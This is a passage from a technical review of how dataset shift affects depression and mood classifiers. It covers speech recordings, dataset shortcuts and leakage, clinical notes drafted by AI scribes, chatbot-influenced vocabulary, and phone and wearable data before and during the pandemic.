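Adaptation improved every score. Across the seven kinds of noise, the average rose from 48.7 to 57.7, reversing a little over two-fifths of the drop that the noise had caused.

Some scores are still very poor after adaptation. With other people talking in the background, the adapted model scored 47.3, while a coin toss would score about 50. That estimate comes from two weaker models in the study, which labelled everyone healthy and scored 33.2, implying that about half the test recordings came from healthy people. The 48.7 on DAIC-WOZ is also about what a coin toss would score, since under a third of that dataset's participants were depressed. The gains across gender are more useful, because they raised the model from roughly chance to well above it.

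Unlike the adaptation of the cough classifier, this method does not match the distribution of new recordings to that of old ones, so a change in the share of depressed people cannot cause the same kind of error. Its main drawback is that it needs 20 extra rounds of training for every recording. The study compared it with unadapted networks, but not with remedies that need less computation, such as removing the noise or adding noise to the training data.

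### Recognising the dataset instead of depression

Because most depression datasets are small, researchers often combine several. This creates the same opportunity for a shortcut as the tuberculosis recordings from different countries. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, calculated how well a model could do if it knew only which dataset a recording came from. Suppose it gives everyone in dataset k a score equal to p_k, the share of people in that dataset who are depressed. Its AUROC is

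$$\frac{\sum_{p_j>p_k}P_jN_k+\tfrac12\sum_{p_j=p_k}P_jN_k}{PN}$$

where P_k and N_k are the numbers of depressed and non-depressed people in dataset k, and P and N are the totals. With two datasets of 100 people, one with 50 depressed and the other with 10, the AUROC is 0.74 without any information about an individual.

In five real datasets in English, Mandarin and Italian, with 590 speakers altogether, predicting depression only from which dataset a recording came from would give an AUROC of 0.697. Depression models could have used this shortcut, because a simple classifier could identify the dataset from a recording with at least 97.5% accuracy. The depression models had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.73 when the training and test data both included all five datasets. When the researchers held out a whole dataset for testing, the AUROCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, no better than chance.

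Differences in prevalence explain some of this gap, but how much is uncertain. When Polak and colleagues removed people until about 19% of those in each dataset were depressed, the gap for one speech network shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing the same number of people without changing the prevalences left the gap at 0.209. But when they shuffled the labels within each dataset, so that only the prevalences remained informative, the average gap for four networks was just 0.060. For the network in the first experiment, importance weighting reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.194.

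Holding out a dataset is also a severe test, because the language, the interview and the definition of depression may all change at once. Some models still transfer to some extent. In *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech* (Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues, 2015), predictions from some models trained on German speech correlated with depression ratings of hospital patients recorded in another language. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) applied depression models to people with multiple sclerosis and found only a modest loss of performance for acoustic features.

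A single dataset can contain shortcuts too. With speech embeddings, Jouaiti and Ma obtained a weighted F1 score of 0.74 on DAIC-WOZ from both the full recordings and the non-speech parts. With a large set of acoustic measures, the scores were 0.66 and 0.67 respectively. These two scores are weak evidence of a shortcut, because labelling everybody healthy would also score about 0.66. With a third, smaller set of measures, the full recordings scored higher than the non-speech parts, 0.75 against 0.66.

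### A re-evaluation of 25 audio studies

Much of the field depends on the DAIC-WOZ dataset. *The Illusion of Detection*, a preprint by Sha, Qualter and colleagues, re-examined 25 studies from a systematic review of depression detection and found that 20 had used it. Twelve studies had leakage between training and test data, or a high risk of it, usually because the same person's recordings appeared in both. Only one study had repeated its training with several random seeds, which determine things such as the model's starting state.

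The evidence of leakage varies in strength. For two studies, the evidence is that the training and validation curves look suspiciously alike, and for another, it is that the paper focuses on identifying speakers.

Sha and colleagues showed how leakage can inflate results, using a classifier that gives each recording the majority label of the five most similar ones. They cut recordings in half, trained on first halves and tested on second halves. Sensitivity was 42% when the test speakers were new and 60% when the training data could include the first halves of their recordings. Specificity stayed at 68%, so balanced accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. Plain accuracy also varied with the seed, from 50% to 76% over 50 runs.

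However, leakage alone does not explain the published results. In the figures tabulated by Sha and colleagues, balanced accuracy averages about 78% for both the 12 suspect studies and the other 13. The second group may have had other flaws, such as favourable random seeds or leaks that are not apparent from the papers.

Sha and colleagues then tried to detect depression in Bridge2AI, a collection of voice recordings from specialty clinics in North America. About 100 participants had PHQ scores of 10 or more. The best of three simple classifiers using eleven acoustic measures had a balanced accuracy of 54%, and a neural network that tracked sound frequencies over time did no better than chance. The preprint concludes that there is no reliable evidence that mental disorders can be detected from audio.

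That conclusion is too broad, because the experiment shows only that simple acoustic features failed on a passage that everyone read aloud. It used neither transcripts nor pretrained speech networks, and many participants had come to the clinics with voice or neurological disorders, which could have hidden the effects of depression. With only 100 depressed people in the study, the true balanced accuracy could also be almost 60%, rather than the measured 54%. The study is a good reason to distrust high scores from small acoustic datasets, but it provides little evidence about models that use words.

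### Larger field studies

The strongest counter-evidence comes from ordinary phone calls. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025), by researchers at Highmark Health, Johns Hopkins and Ellipsis, analysed 2,007 calls between health plan members and case managers from January 2019 to January 2023. Annotators first removed the part of each call in which the case manager read out the questionnaire. Ellipsis used two-thirds of the calls to adjust a model that combined sound and words, then made predictions for the other 671 without seeing their questionnaire scores. The AUROC was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72%.

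These were real conversations, and no speaker appeared in both sets, which answers two of the objections to earlier work. But the researchers split the calls randomly, so the result does not show whether a model from 2019 would still work in 2023. The transcripts also included the case managers' words. A case manager who had just heard a member's answers may have spoken differently for the rest of the call, and the model could have detected the difference.

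The paper reports the same AUROC for every subgroup by age, sex, type of call and social vulnerability, although another measure of agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 across these groups. Identical values are implausible in groups as small as 51 people, and probably reflect an error in the tables.

A larger study covered nearly 15,000 adults in the United States and Canada. *Can a simple voice note help detect depression before symptoms worsen?* (Rai, 2026) reports that the study's voice tool flagged over 70% of moderate to severe cases, often from 25 seconds of speech. That sensitivity is useful only if the tool does not also flag a large share of healthy people.

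### Seasons, colds and allergies

Respiratory illness can alter recorded speech. In the UK COVID-19 study, a classifier that used one spoken sentence was largely detecting symptoms such as coughs and sore throats. None of the depression studies here measured how much a cold or an allergy reduces accuracy.

RADAR-MDD, a European study of people with a history of depression, has data that could answer the question. From August 2019, it asked 585 participants in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands to record themselves every two weeks for 18 months. *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* (Cummins, Dineley and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in all three languages, people read a set text more slowly and quietly when their symptoms were worse. The analysis adjusted for age, height, gender and education, but not for season, colds or allergies. The associations were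 small, so even a slight seasonal change in the voice could matter. Speaking one standard deviation faster was associated with a PHQ score 0.20 to 0.44 points lower on a 24-point scale.

Lu and colleagues made the only direct seasonal comparison among these studies. Their acoustic model had an AUROC of 0.818 in summer and 0.769 during the rest of the year, while their word-based model scored 0.838 and 0.821. They did not mark either difference as significant. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.10 for the acoustic difference. The lower scores outside summer are consistent with winter colds obscuring the signs of depression, but different people took part in different seasons and nobody recorded who had a cold.

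Depression was also less common in the summer sessions (20% compared with 27%). A model trained on these data could learn to associate a blocked nose with depression, much as searches about school basketball came to predict flu.

### Products in 2026

Published studies do not show which depression screening products are in routine use in 2026, and none of the developer studies described here reports accuracy year by year. The Highmark paper still describes use in case managers' daily work as a future step. O'Connell (2026), in *2027 Trends in Vocal Biomarkers and Ambient Listening to Watch*, expects voice analysis to move into hospital safety work, but O'Connell runs Canary Speech, which sells it, and a forecast is not evidence that accuracy lasts. Ellipsis could get some evidence on whether it does by training a model on the calls it has already analysed from 2019 and 2020 and testing it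 on those from 2022.

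## Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes

Word-based depression models depend on the software that writes the transcript. In many clinics, software now also drafts the medical note. An AI scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician, transcribes it with speech recognition, and uses a language model to draft a note from the transcript, which the clinician then edits and signs. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) points out that billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may all rely on the signed note. A classifier trained on notes that clinicians typed may therefore have to process a new kind of text, even if the patients are the same.

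Clinicians already use AI scribes, and researchers have measured how they change real notes. There is little evidence on how those changes affect classifiers, and most of it comes from simulations.

### How many clinicians use a scribe

HealthDay (2026) reports that 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions had adopted an AI scribe, in a study that ended in August 2025. The share is probably higher now. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that about 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, use one, as do 40% of 598 British general practitioners surveyed. The British users had it running in 60% of their consultations on average, so even one doctor's notes can be a mix of those drafted with a scribe and those written without one.

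### What clinicians change in the drafts

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 draft sections with the final versions. The notes came from 34,726 visits at the University of California, Irvine, between December 2023 and April 2025. The researchers used a dictionary to count lay terms, such as "high blood pressure", and clinical terms, such as "hypertension".

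| | Drafts | Final notes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay terms | 3,814,042 | 2,742,428 | −28.1% |
| Clinical terms | 4,511,917 | 3,200,742 | −29.1% |

Clinicians mainly cut text from the drafts. The paper concludes that they shift the wording from conversational to clinical, but the totals give little support for this, because lay terms made up 45.8% of the matches in the drafts and 46.1% in the final notes. When clinicians deleted a lay term, the matching clinical term appeared in the same section only about 1.2% of the time. "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in ten sections.

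Clinicians varied widely in how much they edited. Of the 207 with enough notes to compare, 28 removed an average of 133 lay terms per section, while four did not change the terminology.

Hedges such as "likely" and "cannot rule out" matter for classification because they distinguish a suspected illness from a confirmed one. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,811 pairs of sections from two vendors' scribes. When clinicians reworded sentences, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards uncertainty.

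However, the reworded passages also became longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, so the rate of hedging rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 hedges per 100 words. The count of removed hedges covers only reworded sentences, not the 216,199 that clinicians deleted outright, and the list of hedges includes "or" and "if". Clinicians did adjust individual claims, for example by changing "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, but the study does not establish that scribes hedge too little.

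### Scribe notes compared with other notes

Comparing drafts with final notes cannot show how either differs from what clinicians wrote before they had a scribe. Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) made that comparison with 6,026 outpatient notes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, matching notes from the same clinicians before and after they started using one of two scribes. With both products, the history of the patient's illness became longer, with longer sentences and fewer ambiguous words. It also had lower perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

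$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each of the N words, based on the words before it. If every word gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity is unsurprising in text that another language model drafted, but it means the histories had become more standardised. The section on assessment and treatment plans changed less, and less consistently.

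In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the AI scribe's notes were longer in most sections but contained fewer symptom variables, partly because doctors had not described their examination findings aloud.

Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on how a classifier would respond, in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score symptoms in six areas, each from 0 to 10, in 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. The groups were similar in age, sex, race and answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

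| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 score | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average length, in characters | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 |
| GPT-4o score for negative emotion | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o score for arousal and its regulation | 2.84 | 2.43 | 2.05 |
| Visits with a depression code | 9% | 12% | 12% |

The AI-scribed notes had the highest scores in all six areas. Length cannot fully explain this, because the human scribes' notes were even longer. If the negative emotion scores were normally distributed, about 21% of notes with an AI scribe and 14% with no scribe would score 4 or above, which the researchers defined as at least moderate. These shares are rough because real scores cannot fall below zero. Still, a screen with a fixed threshold would probably flag more people when an AI scribe was used, even if they were no more depressed.

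The higher scores may still be right, because patients may have mentioned symptoms that clinicians used to leave out. The study had no recordings to check the notes against.

Diagnosis codes were rarer with an AI scribe. A classifier trained to predict them from unscribed notes would detect more symptoms in the scribe's text, even though there were fewer codes to predict. Some of the difference in codes came from differences between the patients, since 17% of the AI-scribe group had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20% of the unscribed group. After adjustment for this and other differences, the odds of a depression code, an antidepressant prescription or a psychiatric referral were still 17% lower with an AI scribe.

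### How these changes could mislead a classifier

Researchers have measured the changes in the text, but the effects on a classifier trained on clinicians' own notes are mostly conjecture. In the simplest case, a longer note could change the output of a logistic regression on word counts. Suppose the words in a note add 1.0 to a starting log-odds of −3, for a probability of 12%. A note 1.7 times as long with the same mix of words would add 1.7, raising the probability to 21%. Using each word's share of the text instead of its count avoids this error. Many models such as BERT accept only about 512 word pieces at once, so a longer history could push the doctor's assessment past the cut-off.

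AI scribes could cause concept shift by recording symptoms that clinicians used to omit. A clinician typing from memory leaves out most of the conversation, so a mention of poor sleep may mean that the clinician thought it important. A scribe may include it because the patient said it. Suppose that 10% of patients are depressed, and that clinicians mention poor sleep in 60% of notes on depressed patients and 10% of other notes. A patient whose note mentions it then has a 40% chance of being depressed. If a scribe mentions it in 80% of notes on depressed patients and 40% of other notes, the chance is 18%.

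Abbreviations are another possible cause. If a scribe writes "shortness of breath" where the doctor used to type "SOB", a word-count model can't use the weight it learned for the abbreviation. None of these studies counted abbreviations, although a drop in their use would fit the fall in ambiguous words that Li and colleagues found. A scribe could also change a note's meaning by dropping a hedge, so that "possible pneumonia" becomes a diagnosis.

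Each vendor's product also has its own phrasing. Li and colleagues found that the effects on language varied by vendor, and in Zhou and colleagues' study, the edits leaned more towards uncertainty for one vendor than for the other. A second shift could therefore occur if a hospital changes vendors or a vendor updates its language model. Unlike with Valencia's new record system, the hospital may not know when such an update happened.

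### The note's author as a hidden variable

While only some clinicians use scribes, a hospital's archive contains notes by different kinds of author. In 198,000 emergency visits that Mass General Brigham reviewed, doctors used an AI scribe in 4.3%, a human scribe in 8% and no scribe in the rest. If a classifier does not know the author a, it learns an average:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a P(y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

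This average changes as scribes spread, even if each type of author keeps writing in the same way. In the example of poor sleep, if patients with and without a scribe are equally likely to be depressed, the figures are:

| Notes drafted by a scribe | Chance of depression, given a mention of poor sleep |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 21% | 30% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 100% | 18% |

A model trained when AI scribes drafted 21% of notes would learn a figure of 30%, which is too low for clinicians' own notes and too high for those drafted by scribes. Recording whether a clinician or a scribe drafted each note would let developers fit or calibrate the model separately for each type. That label would still be crude, because some clinicians rewrite the scribe's draft and others barely edit it.

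A classifier can also use signs of who or what wrote the note as a shortcut. Castro and colleagues identified AI-scribed visits by a statement in the note that the patient had consented to the recording, and a classifier could use the same statement. In their data, AI-scribed visits were less likely to have a depression code, so the consent statement would count as evidence against depression. The shortcut is weak there, since scoring patients only by whether they had an AI scribe or no scribe would give an AUROC of 0.54 for predicting a depression code. It would be stronger in a hospital where primary care used scribes and psychiatry did not, and it would fail once psychiatry adopted them too.

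Removing the consent statement might not hide whether a physician or a language model wrote the note. In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, physicians and language models wrote notes on the same psychiatric cases. The models' notes formed separate clusters when compared by how much editing it takes to turn one note into another, but not when compared by shared word sequences.

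### Simulated losses

None of the studies described here measured how much accuracy a classifier trained on clinicians' notes loses when it extracts diagnoses, predicts risk or assigns billing codes from real scribe notes. Medical Economics reports a study in which scribe users billed for slightly more work with no rise in rejected claims, but these results do not measure the accuracy of automated coding.

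In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three small language models to rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes from MIMIC, a public research archive. They then trained and tested classifiers on either the original or the rephrased notes. Results were similar for predicting death in hospital, readmission and payment group. For assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on finer detail, the F1 score was 4% to 10% lower with the rephrased notes. Rephrasing in chunks of about 150 words recovered much of the loss but introduced more unsupported statements.

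These classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of text, so the lower coding score reflects information missing from the notes. A classifier that was not trained on such notes might also misread the information that remains.

A second simulation separated the effects of content and wording. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted AI-written summaries into 300 hospital records and had seven language models write an account of each stay. When the summaries made up a quarter of the record, the models' accounts overlapped less with the doctor's, by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points, than when copied notes were inserted instead. Rewording the copied notes had no clear effect. For current language models, what a summary includes seems to matter more than how it is worded. Older classifiers that count words are likely to be more sensitive to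 wording.

The researchers also added an unsupported diagnosis to a note as a possibility. The main model repeated it in about 25% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's illness and in 16% when it rarely does. Standard quality scores hardly changed. A doctor who reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses judged that only 14 were truly unsupported, so these rates partly reflect reasonable suspicions.

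Redundant text can directly affect classification by older models. In *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* (2022), adding duplicate notes turned some correct predictions into wrong ones. Removing redundant text usually did little harm and sometimes helped, so it is worth trying on scribe notes.

Lay wording may also be a problem for newer models. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical language models lost accuracy when exam cases were retold in a patient's voice. Scribe drafts are a milder case because they mix lay and clinical terms.

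Training on both kinds of note is another possible fix. When Liu, Soni and Nguyen added rephrased notes to the originals, the F1 score for coding original notes rose from 0.564 to 0.570, and the score for rare codes rose from 0.04 to 0.10. They did not test the model trained on both kinds on rephrased notes, which is the result a hospital using AI scribes would need.

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), models that learned to write reports from their predecessors' output kept common diagnoses such as pneumonia but lost uncommon findings. A classifier trained to predict laboratory test results would not be learning from its predecessors' output, but it could still perform worse if the scribe stopped mentioning rare findings.

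### An experiment to measure the loss

As a first test, researchers could train a classifier on the original MIMIC notes and evaluate it on the rephrased versions. Liu, Soni and Nguyen left this test out because differences in style would have confounded their measure of information content. A study of dataset shift, however, needs to include the effect of style. The test would only approximate the effect of a scribe, since the rephrased notes were shorter than the originals and scribe notes tend to be longer.

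A stronger experiment would produce two notes from each visit. The treating clinician would edit and sign the scribe's draft as usual, while a colleague in the room wrote a separate note without seeing the draft. Researchers would then run a classifier trained before scribes were introduced on both sets of notes and compare its sensitivity, specificity and calibration. Both sets would cover the same patients and visits, so differences in illness could not explain different results. The outcome used to judge the classifier should come from outside the note, such as from a questionnaire or laboratory test, because billing codes can depend on what the note contains.

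Such a study would have to be large. About 5% of the patients in Castro and colleagues' study had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, so 2,000 visits would include about 100 patients with such a score. If the two notes led to different predictions for a fifth of them, the estimated change in sensitivity would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

A study using existing records would be cheaper. Because clinicians start using scribes at different times, researchers could compare the change in a classifier's errors among new users with the change over the same months among non-users. This would remove the effects of season and hospital-wide policy, but not the effects of other changes clinicians made when they adopted a scribe.

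### Chatbots and everyday language

Chatbots may also change what patients say before any scribe records it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended). To estimate how common each word that ChatGPT favours would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same course before its release in November 2022.

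In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%). It later fell to 15% below the estimate, as newer models replaced the early ones and people came to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

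An experiment with 496 people directly tested whether a chatbot's word choice changes people's own. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The experiment shows that people pick up a chatbot's words, but it doesn't show whether they keep using them for months.

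Neither part of the study tested a health classifier. Words such as "delve" are unlikely to affect a depression model's output much, so any effect on spoken screening may be small. Written text is more exposed because people can paste in a chatbot's words without picking them up themselves. A chatbot asked to polish a post about feeling hopeless might remove the slang, repetition or bluntness that a classifier relies on. Researchers could test this conjecture by collecting posts before and after such editing, along with a current depression questionnaire from each writer, and running the same classifier on both versions.

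## Predicting mood from phone and wearable data before and during the pandemic

Phones and wearables can track behaviour without recording speech or text, so new slang or a new note template does not affect the data they collect. The data do depend on people's routines, and lockdowns changed almost everyone's routine at once in March 2020. Researchers have trained models to predict depression and anxiety from such data and tested them on other years, including 2020 and 2021. All the tests described here used archived research data, and no clinic acted on the predictions.

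### From sensors to a mood score

*GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical set-up. Students at a US university installed an app that recorded their location, phone unlocking, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, a rough measure of how much company they had. They also wore a Fitbit that recorded steps and sleep. Software turned these records into daily features, such as hours at home, number of places visited and time asleep.

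Each week the students completed the PHQ-4, four questions about anxiety and depression with a total score from 0 to 12. The models used the previous four weeks of features to predict whether the score would be above 2, which indicates at least mild symptoms. Students who slept less or unlocked their phones more at night had more symptoms in every year of the study. These were the strongest consistent links, with correlations above 0.1, so no single behaviour predicts a person's mood well.

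### Why a lockdown breaks the link

In ordinary times, long hours at home can be a sign of withdrawal. Suppose that 45% of students have symptoms, and that 40% of them spend most of the week at home, compared with 15% of the others. A student who stays at home has a 69% chance of having symptoms. If 95% of students with symptoms and 90% of the others stay at home during a lockdown, that chance falls to 46%, about the same as for any student. This is concept shift, like the change in what "isolated" meant in social media posts. A model trained before the lockdown would still estimate 69% for students who stay at home, and would therefore flag nearly everybody.

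In the GLOBEM data, students' daily steps were down by nearly half in 2020 and 2021, and they visited fewer places and spent more time on their phones. *Mental Health and Behavior of College Students During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) followed 217 undergraduates. The students sat more, used their phones more and reported more depression and anxiety, according to a 2024 review, *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*. A model therefore has to separate changes caused by worse mood from changes caused by the restrictions.

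In the GLOBEM data, students who often used their phones in the morning were more likely to report symptoms before the pandemic, but less likely to in 2020 and 2021. Xu and colleagues suggest that people now needed their phones for all kinds of daily tasks, so low use could indicate a loss of interest. They searched many features for such reversals, which makes chance findings more likely, but they counted only those where the link was significant in both years before the pandemic and in both 2020 and 2021. The 2020 and 2021 results are not independent, though, because 90 of the 195 students in 2021 had also taken part in 2020.

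Ibáñez, Condominas and colleagues (2024), in *Pre- and post-COVID 19 outbreak relationship between physical activity and depressive symptoms*, studied 95 Spanish adults with a history of depression who wore Fitbits. From November 2019 to October 2020, each extra hour of sitting per day was associated with a depression score 0.29 points higher on a 24-point scale. The association was significant before the pandemic and after most restrictions ended in June 2020, but not during the lockdown or the gradual reopening. Only 47 people had enough data during the lockdown, with about two assessments each, so the study could easily have missed a weak association in that period.

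### Eighteen algorithms on four years of data

The GLOBEM datasets cover ten weeks of each spring from 2018 to 2021, with 155, 218, 137 and 195 students. Some took part more than once, so the total is 497 different people. Xu and colleagues compared nine earlier methods for detecting depression, eight general methods for making models robust to new conditions, and their own method, Reorder. The table shows the balanced accuracy of five of these 18 methods.

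| Method | Same students, later in the same year | A year left out of training | Across the start of the pandemic | Returning students in other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules | 69.1% | 50.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| Trends and turning points | 64.9% | 53.6% | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Reorder | 62.6% | 54.7% | 52.5% | 57.3% |
| Plain neural network | 56.8% | 51.0% | 51.4% | 53.4% |
| Adversarial training | 52.6% | 51.4% | 51.4% | 48.2% |

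The first method looks for combinations of behaviours that are more common among students with symptoms. The second calculates how fast each behaviour is changing and when its trend changed. Adversarial training, which helped with voices recorded on an iPhone, is meant to remove signs of which year the data came from. None of the 18 methods reached 55% (chance is 50%) on a year left out of training.

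The first column is a poor guide to performance on new users because the models trained on the first 80% of each student's data and predicted the rest. Behaviour is distinctive enough to identify people. A simple classifier given one day's features picked the right student and year out of 705 possibilities 46% of the time. A model could therefore learn which students usually report symptoms and predict each student's usual result. A useful comparison would be a rule that repeats each student's previous questionnaire result, like the check on Google Flu Trends that repeated last week's official figure. The paper compares the methods only with a rule that gives everyone the same answer.

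A companion study by Xu, Liu and colleagues, *GLOBEM*, helps separate the effect of new people from the effect of a new year. It used data from the same university in 2018 and 2019 and from a second university, and tested models on students who were not in the training data. The next table combines the two papers' results for the first university, averaged over 2018 and 2019.

| Tested on | Behaviour rules | Trends and turning points |
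|---|---|---|
| The same students, later in the same year | 66% | 63% |
| Other students in the same year | 55% | 61% |
| A year left out of training | 52% | 54% |

The behaviour rules lost most of their accuracy on new students, while the other method lost most of its accuracy when the year changed. The comparison is rough because the companion study did not use call or Bluetooth data. The 2018 labels are also less reliable because students did not complete the PHQ-4 that year. The researchers instead inferred the result from two other questions, using a rule that was right 74.5% of the time on the 2019 data.

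Earlier papers had reported much better results on their own data. One method with a published balanced accuracy of 76% scored 50.5% in the companion study, even though the researchers had every type of feature the method needed.

### How much of the loss was due to the pandemic?

The benchmark cannot show whether the pandemic reduced accuracy for new users, because the models barely outperformed chance even without it. In the companion study, whose data end before the pandemic, Reorder had an AUROC of 0.542 when trained on one year and tested on the other. Across the start of the pandemic, its AUROC was 0.539.

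Results for returning students suggest a larger effect. Reorder's AUROC was 0.67 for 2018 and 0.70 for 2019, but 0.53 for 2020 and 0.52 for 2021. Three older methods that rely heavily on location scored between 0.33 and 0.43 for 2020. A score well below 0.5 means the model tended to rank students in the wrong order, as one would expect if staying at home no longer indicated withdrawal. But these groups were small, and one of the three methods also scored 0.36 for 2019.

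### Reorder's puzzle

Reorder trains a network on a second task alongside depression detection. Its training software cuts a four-week record into ten segments of about three days and shuffles them. The network must then identify which of 200 preselected orders the software used. Ten segments could come in more than 3.6 million orders, too many for the network to learn. The total loss is

$$L=L_c+\alpha L_r$$

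where L_c is the error in detecting depression, L_r is the error in identifying the order, and α sets the weight of the puzzle. Accuracy was best with α at about 0.2. After training, the network receives records in their normal order.

To solve the puzzle, the network has to learn how behaviour changes from one day to the next. For example, students travel further on Saturdays and sleep longer at weekends. Many people share these patterns, but their usual number of steps or hours at home varies widely. The weekly cycle also remained visible in 2020, so a model can reasonably rely on it in a lockdown.

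In the companion study, the puzzle raised the AUROC on unseen datasets from 0.516 to 0.575. Reorder also trains on blends of pairs of records, but blending alone scored 0.517, so nearly all the gain came from the puzzle. The researchers still consider 0.575 too low for real use.

### TimeSRL's verbal descriptions

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, tried to make predictions depend less on exact numbers. A language model first describes two weeks of sensor data in words, including which habits were stable and which days stood out. It then predicts the student's score from that description alone.

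Nobody had written ideal descriptions for the model to copy, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. For each record, the model produced eight descriptions and predictions. Each pair earned a reward of

$$r=\exp\left(-\frac{(p-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where p is the predicted score, y is the true score and σ is 1.2. An exact prediction earned 1, an error of one point 0.71 and an error of two points 0.25. Training then made the pairs with above-average rewards more likely.

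The scores come from the two halves of the PHQ-4, which has two questions on anxiety and two on depression. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so each half runs from 0 to 6. The table shows the average error in points when the researchers left out one year at a time. They did not use 2018.

| Method | Anxiety, average | Depression, average | Depression, 2019 | Depression, 2020 | Depression, 2021 |
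|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSRL | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Best earlier method for anxiety | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Reorder | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5, without training on the task | 1.37 | 1.68 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.83 |

TimeSRL's average error is about 3% (0.04 points) lower than that of the best earlier methods. This would make no practical difference to an individual, whose predicted score would still be wrong by more than a point on average.

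The paper does not report the error from giving every student the same score, which may be only slightly higher than 1.26. In an invented set of 100 reports with 30 zeros, 20 ones, 25 twos, 10 threes, 7 fours, 3 fives and 5 sixes, always guessing 1 gives an average error of 1.33. Real scores may be distributed differently, but Reorder's near-chance results on the same datasets also suggest that a model can reach an error of 1.26 with little information about who is depressed.

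The differences are statistically significant, but the test pooled weekly predictions, and several predictions for the same student are not independent. Fan and colleagues also say the years have no students in common, but the original datasets include many returning students. Unless the researchers removed them, some of the test students were also in the training data.

On College Experience, a second student dataset with milder differences between its parts, TimeSRL had almost no advantage. Its error for anxiety was 1.08, compared with 1.09 for Reorder, and both methods had an error of 1.13 for depression.

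GPT-5's results are more informative about the pandemic. Without training on this task, it had to rely on general assumptions about what behaviour means. Its error for depression rose by half between 2019 and 2020, although the share of weekly reports with symptoms fell slightly, from 52% to 47%. An example from May 2020 suggests why. A student with an anxiety score of 1 had spent most of two weeks at home and had one very short night. GPT-5's summary of the data described "avoidance, and social withdrawal", and it then predicted a score of 4. TimeSRL described the short night as an isolated disruption and correctly predicted a 1. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

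Describing the data in words improved anxiety predictions only when combined with reinforcement learning. Without training, the small language model behind TimeSRL had an average anxiety error of 2.19 when it predicted directly from the numbers and 3.42 when it wrote a description first. Reinforcement learning reduced the error to 1.34 without descriptions and 1.24 with them.

### Seasons and university terms

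Mood and routine also change with the seasons. *Seasonality in mood disorders* reports general agreement that many people with depression or bipolar disorder have seasonal symptoms, but no agreement on whether day length, sunlight, temperature or air pressure matters most.

Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing seasonal and weather effects on depression and physical activity*, followed 428 people with a history of depression in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands for a year. They grouped participants by how their average depression score varied between seasons. Scores stayed stable in one of the four groups and peaked at different times of year in the others. If these patterns are real, adding the date to a model would not be enough to account for the seasons, because winter would raise the risk for some people and lower it for others.

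One year of data is weak evidence of a seasonal pattern. Someone who happened to have an episode in April would appear to have spring depression, and the grouping method would produce groups with different peaks even if episodes occurred at random. A second year of data would show whether the same people's symptoms peaked in the same season.

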